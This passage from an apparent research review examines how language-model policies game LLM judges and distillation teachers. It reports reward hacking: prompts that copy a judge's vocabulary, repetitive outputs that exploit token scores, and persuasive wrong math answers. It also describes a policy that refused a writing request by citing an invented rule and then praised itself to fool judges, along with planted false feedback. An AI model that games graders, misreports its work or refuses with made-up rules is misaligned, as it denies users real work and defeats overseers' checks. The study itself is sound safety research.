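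An optimiser can also exploit faults in the scoring code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions for a model used to rate code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model wrote prose without ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop accepted the broken prompt.

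*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes another case, in which a new prompt copied the vocabulary that a judge preferred. The judge then accepted 80.0 per cent of explanations, up from 23.1 per cent, but the system's precision in finding defects didn't change. One engineer reported these cases from production systems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

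Detailed reasons could make this kind of gaming easier. A policy that receives only a score must happen to produce a phrase the judge rewards, while an editor that reads "the explanation never mentions liability" can add the word at once. Lumer and colleagues did not find this effect. The gap between validation and held-out gains was 0.043 with detailed feedback and 0.061 with only the total score, though two runs of each are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

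A good score is usually still partly informative. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA with 17 models and found that those with higher final validation scores also tended to do better in held-out tests. Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks override the judge. For example, a check for missing ratings would have stopped the broken rubric.

### What stays in the prompt

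A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the fixed weights can already produce. This may be why GRPO did better on AIME-2025, although that test has only 30 problems. In the May 2026 experiment with graders, updating the proxy's prompt also recovered much less of the gap than fine-tuning did. Feedback Descent's result can be even narrower, such as a single molecule, and finding it doesn't add to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

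Keeping the lesson in text also adds computation to each query. Lumer and colleagues' agent used about 32 per cent more tokens per query with its new prompts, mostly because they led it to retrieve more material. But people can read a prompt, undo edits to it or use it with another model. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

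But reading a prompt doesn't reveal all of its effects. Wahi points out that limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit the change in behaviour the way a KL penalty does. The trivia prompt is an extreme example.

### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Developers can remove a long prompt by training the model to behave as if it were still there, a procedure called context distillation. The model answers many requests with the optimised prompt $s$, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answers without $s$. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, the loss is

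$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x, s)$ for every request. The GEPA and Feedback Descent experiments do not include this step, so the following account comes from the formula.

In SDPO, the student can't fully match the teacher because the teacher's extra text changes from one attempt to the next. Here every request comes with the same prompt, so this problem doesn't arise.

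Suppose a prompt for the library summaries now contains the rule "Give no figure that the article lacks." The table uses made-up probabilities for the prompted model.

| Summary | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 0.55 | +1.01 |
| Invented figure | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| Missing name | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.29 |

As in SDPO, the log-ratio acts as an implicit scalar reward. Here it depends on the wording of the prompt, so two prompts with the same validation score but different rules would lead to different weight updates.

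Distillation also copies any tricks that got past the acceptance step. If a judge liked the sentence "All figures checked against the article" and the prompt asks for it, the student learns to write that sentence whether or not it has checked the figures. An engineer could delete the request from the prompt before distillation, but removing the habit afterwards takes more training.

How much of the lesson the student learns depends on the requests used for training. If none of the articles would lead the model to invent a figure, its answers will be much the same with and without the rule, and the student will learn little about it. Memorised answers like those in Lumer and colleagues' prompt would probably transfer only if the training requests included similar questions.

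Developers can also train on the results of critiques without copying the prompted model. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that revises its work after reading error messages. Its successful and failed attempts later become data for preference optimisation, which turns what the agent learned from the messages back into labels. Context distillation keeps more of the effect of a critique's reasoning, but its loss gives the prompted model's bad answers the same weight as its good ones. A checker could remove bad answers first, and the student would then learn from whatever answers passed.

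## How a policy can exploit a teacher or a critic

Policies have learned to exploit both token-by-token scores and judges that reason before scoring, even though a policy has to satisfy a detailed training signal at many points instead of one. The exploits often differ from those that work on simpler rewards. Training on critiques can go wrong in three ways. The critic can misjudge the answer, converting the critique into a training signal can distort it, and the feedback can be false, by mistake or because someone planted it.

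### A teacher that scores tokens

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a separate, fixed teacher model scores each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher's log-probabilities as a reward. As in SDPO, each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The experiment shows that dense signals can be gamed, but it doesn't test whether critiques can, because the teacher neither writes nor reads them.

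Cui and colleagues trained student models on mathematics for 100 rounds. In one run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a model produced by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model. In another, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model without instruction training. The table shows results on 90 competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Cut off at the length limit, % | Severe repetition, % |
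|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B teacher | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Its student before training | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Its student after training | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Its student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The Qwen3-4B student became a little more accurate, but nearly all its answers ran to the limit of about 8,000 tokens. The training curves did not show the problem, since the loss and the advantages settled as smoothly as in the JustRL run. Although the training signal was wrong, the student optimised it successfully. It learned to favour the answers its teacher scored highest over those its teacher scored lowest, far more strongly than the JustRL student did.

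### Why a teacher can favour text it never writes

The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's answers into ten equal groups by their average advantage. With JustRL as the teacher, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, answers in the highest group were almost never correct and were much more often overlong and repetitive. One was a few stray characters followed by "T 10" repeated 2,043 times. Such answers were rare at first but became more common during training, even though the teacher's own answers showed no severe repetition. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B failed as teachers in a similar way.

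A likely explanation is that the teacher scores each token given everything before it. Suppose the student starts to repeat a phrase, and gives the first repeated token a probability of 0.1 while the teacher gives it 0.001. That token's advantage is −4.6. After fifty repetitions, the next token is easy to predict, so the student gives it 0.97 and the teacher 0.99, and its advantage is +0.02. The average over 8,000 tokens is still about +0.02. In an ordinary solution, the teacher might typically give 0.4 to tokens the student gave 0.5, which makes the average −0.22. The repetitive answer therefore scores higher, although the teacher would almost never have started the repetition. These numbers are made up, and Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

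Gaming is different from collapse, which Robert and Qader define as a progressive narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce. Narrowing becomes gaming when the signal favours worse answers. Answers to the same problem became more alike in both runs, but in the JustRL run this made correct answers easier to sample. Even in that run, Cui and colleagues detected no new abilities in the student. With enough attempts, the original model solved 73 of the 90 problems and the trained one solved 65, all of which the original model could also solve. Cui and colleagues searched harder for the original model's solutions, which exaggerates the difference between the totals.

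### Masking and a cleaner starting point

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies that left the teacher unchanged. One masked answers that reached the length limit so they didn't contribute to the loss. The other started from a student already fine-tuned on example answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Training with the Qwen3-4B teacher | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
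| None | 1.4 |
| Distillation | 10.2 |
| Distillation with masking | 13.2 |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned student | 16.4 |

The masked run began to deteriorate but recovered, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still affected training. The fine-tuned student rarely wrote repetitive answers, so the teacher had little repetition to amplify. The student also started as a better model, which accounts for some of its higher score. Masking helped about as much with the 30B teacher, but with the 8B teacher it added only half a point and lowered accuracy on two of the four sets.

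Masking works only against a fault that someone has already identified, so it would miss a trick that produced answers of normal length. Sorting the student's answers by advantage before training is more general, because it can reveal that a teacher favours bad answers of any kind, as long as someone can recognise them as bad.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies a related check to judges, considering how often the policy already writes a certain kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. In its training setup, a policy that writes such answers 4 per cent of the time receives about one undeserved reward per step from a judge that accepts 10 per cent of them. If the policy almost never tries a loophole, training has little to reinforce.

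### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on critics that write. Their policies deceived both the judge used in training and the stronger "gold" judge. When a user asked for an essay about personal habits, one policy refused, cited an invented rule against such requests, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

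The deceptive strategy took a long time to appear. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A shorter experiment would have ended before this jump and might have made reasoning judges look safe.

Training a judge on the gold judge's reasoning blocked some tricks that had worked on score-only judges, but the policy still found one that fooled both the trained judge and the gold judge. Judges that wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning were harder to over-optimise than those that wrote about 43, but the deceptive refusals came from training against the judges with the longest reasoning.

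Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found an advantage for judges that don't reason. They trained judges to choose the better of two stories, either after reasoning or immediately, and used the choices as preference labels for DPO on newly written pairs. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, then rated the policies' stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies with the highest peak ratings were trained with judges that answered immediately. Their ratings later fell by an average of 60 points on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess), compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

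The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether their verdicts were right. When Liu and colleagues trained judges that way, those judges also failed to prevent over-optimisation.

However, Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, and their gold judge also answered without reasoning. When a different model compared stories from the two groups of policies, it preferred those from policies trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from these policies began with the same line, so a policy could get a high gold rating without having learned to write varied fiction.

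### The missing comparison

In both experiments, the policy received only a number or a preference label, whether or not its judge had reasoned. No published experiment appears to compare gaming under critique-based and scalar training at equal optimisation pressure. Kara and Ersoy compared critiques with GRPO, but they measured accuracy on problems with known answers. A direct test would train two copies of a policy, one on a critic's scores and the other on the same critic's text. People or a reliable checker would then judge the quality of both copies' outputs at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

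In the library example, SDPO's formula gave "£2" an advantage of −1.39 when the critic caught the invented figure. If the summary fools the critic, the teacher might instead raise the token's probability from 0.60 to 0.70, which would give it an advantage of +0.15. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would give the whole summary the same positive advantage as a correct one.

SDPO also treats the feedback as fixed when it computes the gradient. If the critic approves the summary because it says "all figures checked", those words get no credit for the approval itself. They are reinforced only if the critique makes the teacher more likely to predict them, for instance by quoting them. This suggests that a policy would gain less from misleading the critic under SDPO than under a scalar reward, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

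### Answers that persuade without being right

In mathematics, researchers can measure exactly how far a judge's approval departs from the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and suppressing its reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. The wrong answers also fooled other models, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 per cent of them.

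Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used judges that only answered yes or no. When a policy with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In an answer that fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

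Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers, while the 3-billion version accepted 86 per cent and the 7-billion version accepted 47 per cent.

Giving the judge a reference solution does not always help. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy learned to write only short phrases that introduce a solution, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them. Retraining the judge made it much more resistant to them. However, a person can easily spot these empty answers but may miss one wrong sum in a fluent solution.

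Zhou argues that a judge shown a candidate answer rates how plausible it looks instead of whether it is correct. Stronger judges and instructions to redo the calculation did not solve this problem, but a "de-anchored" reward designed to avoid it accepted no wrong answers during training. A critic has to see the answer to comment on it, so de-anchoring could at most provide a separate check on the critic's verdict.

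### Faults that the critic can't see

A critic may miss a fault even when the policy does nothing to hide it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed, on average, 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented them. This is mildly encouraging for self-critique, because a model given its own answer as text to review may notice mistakes it would otherwise have built on. But as Tayal and colleagues point out, self-critique can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

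A critic from another company may have many of the same gaps as the policy. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Errors were more correlated among larger and more accurate models. A strong critic therefore leaves the policy fewer faults to exploit than a weak one does, but a strong policy may also overlook the faults that the critic still misses.

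### Training critics to find real faults

Rewarding a critic for its reasons as well as its verdict can improve its judgement. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to guide a model called MetaCritic, which then applies the human critics' standards to examples that have only a preference label. The resulting judges did better than competing ones on seven benchmarks. RM-NLHF took a similar approach, rewarding graders for matching human reasons.

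One of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) depends on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy acts on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improves. A critique of an imaginary fault should therefore score poorly even if the revision is better for other reasons, whereas a reward based only on improvement would give it full credit.

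Both methods rely on another model to assess the critique, so the critic could learn to exploit that model, as RM-NLHF's grader did when it repeated complaints to raise its bonus. The benchmarks also don't test the critics against a policy in training.

### Turning the text into a signal

An accurate critique can still produce a bad update. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training deteriorated when the policy made one attempt per problem and the self-teacher had the raw feedback in its prompt. An error message describes the final result of a mistake, and the teacher has to connect that result to the reasoning behind the mistake while scoring text it did not write.

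The proposed remedy is to write a reflection explaining what caused the failure, then give the reflection to the teacher. With reflections and one attempt per problem, training greatly reduced the number of problems on which all four test answers were wrong. Ordinary SDPO with eight attempts per problem mostly increased the number on which all four were right. The reflections seem to have helped the model learn from failure, though a mistaken reflection would give the teacher a false explanation even when the original feedback was accurate.

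*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training can collapse when a self-teacher rescores answers that are already correct. Its method, FIRE, therefore trains directly on correct answers and uses the feedback only for wrong ones. FIRE also divides the feedback into fields, such as an error message and a failed test, and removes each in turn to measure how the update changes. This can identify a field that has no effect, but it does not show whether a field is true, because a false field may also have a large effect.

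### False and planted feedback

Models often follow criticism whether or not it is justified. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told models that their answers to chemistry questions were wrong, even when they were right. The models treated the criticism as an instruction to change the answer, and they abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of their correct answers while fixing only about 6 per cent of their wrong ones.

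This experiment tested replies to feedback and did not train on the results, but several methods in earlier sections would train the policy on the damaged answers. Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a faulty critic rejects all 100 answers. If the policy abandons 31 per cent of the correct answers and fixes 6 per cent of the wrong ones, about 44 answers are correct after revision. ILF's selector for summaries favours revisions that follow the critique, so it could favour answers changed from right to wrong over correct answers left unchanged. Fine-tuning would then teach the policy to give the wrong answers without any critique.

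A reliable check on the outcome is the best protection. Critique-GRPO compares revisions with known answers, so it would not reward a revision that a false critique had made wrong. RLSD uses a verifier to determine whether to reinforce an answer, so misleading information can only change how much weight each token gets. SDPO has no such safeguard. If a critique contains the false claim that the article never mentions a vote, the teacher may lower the probability of "voted", and the student then learns to avoid an accurate word.

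Where no checker exists, agreement between several attempts may help. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes GATES, a method that samples several reasoning traces from the tutor and trains on their consensus instead of assuming the tutor is right. This should filter out occasional mistakes, but it offers less protection when every trace depends on the same false critique or when the model has a consistent misconception.

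An attacker could also plant false feedback. Tayal and colleagues note that agents that store feedback can carry errors from one task to the next, and that injected text can change their behaviour across sessions. If developers later train on those sessions, the planted feedback could affect the weights even after someone deletes it from the agent's memory.

The policy can also plant a false critique inside its own answer, such as the self-praise that deceived Liu and colleagues' judges. The deception worked even though their prompts already had an obvious defence, which was to use special markers and rules to separate the answer from the critic's instructions.

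No published experiment seems to have planted false critiques in the training data and measured what the policy learns. A simple experiment would replace a small share of the critiques with plausible false ones, all objecting to the same harmless feature, such as naming the council's chair. Researchers could then see how many false critiques it takes before the policy stops naming her, and whether an outcome check or a consensus filter prevents this.
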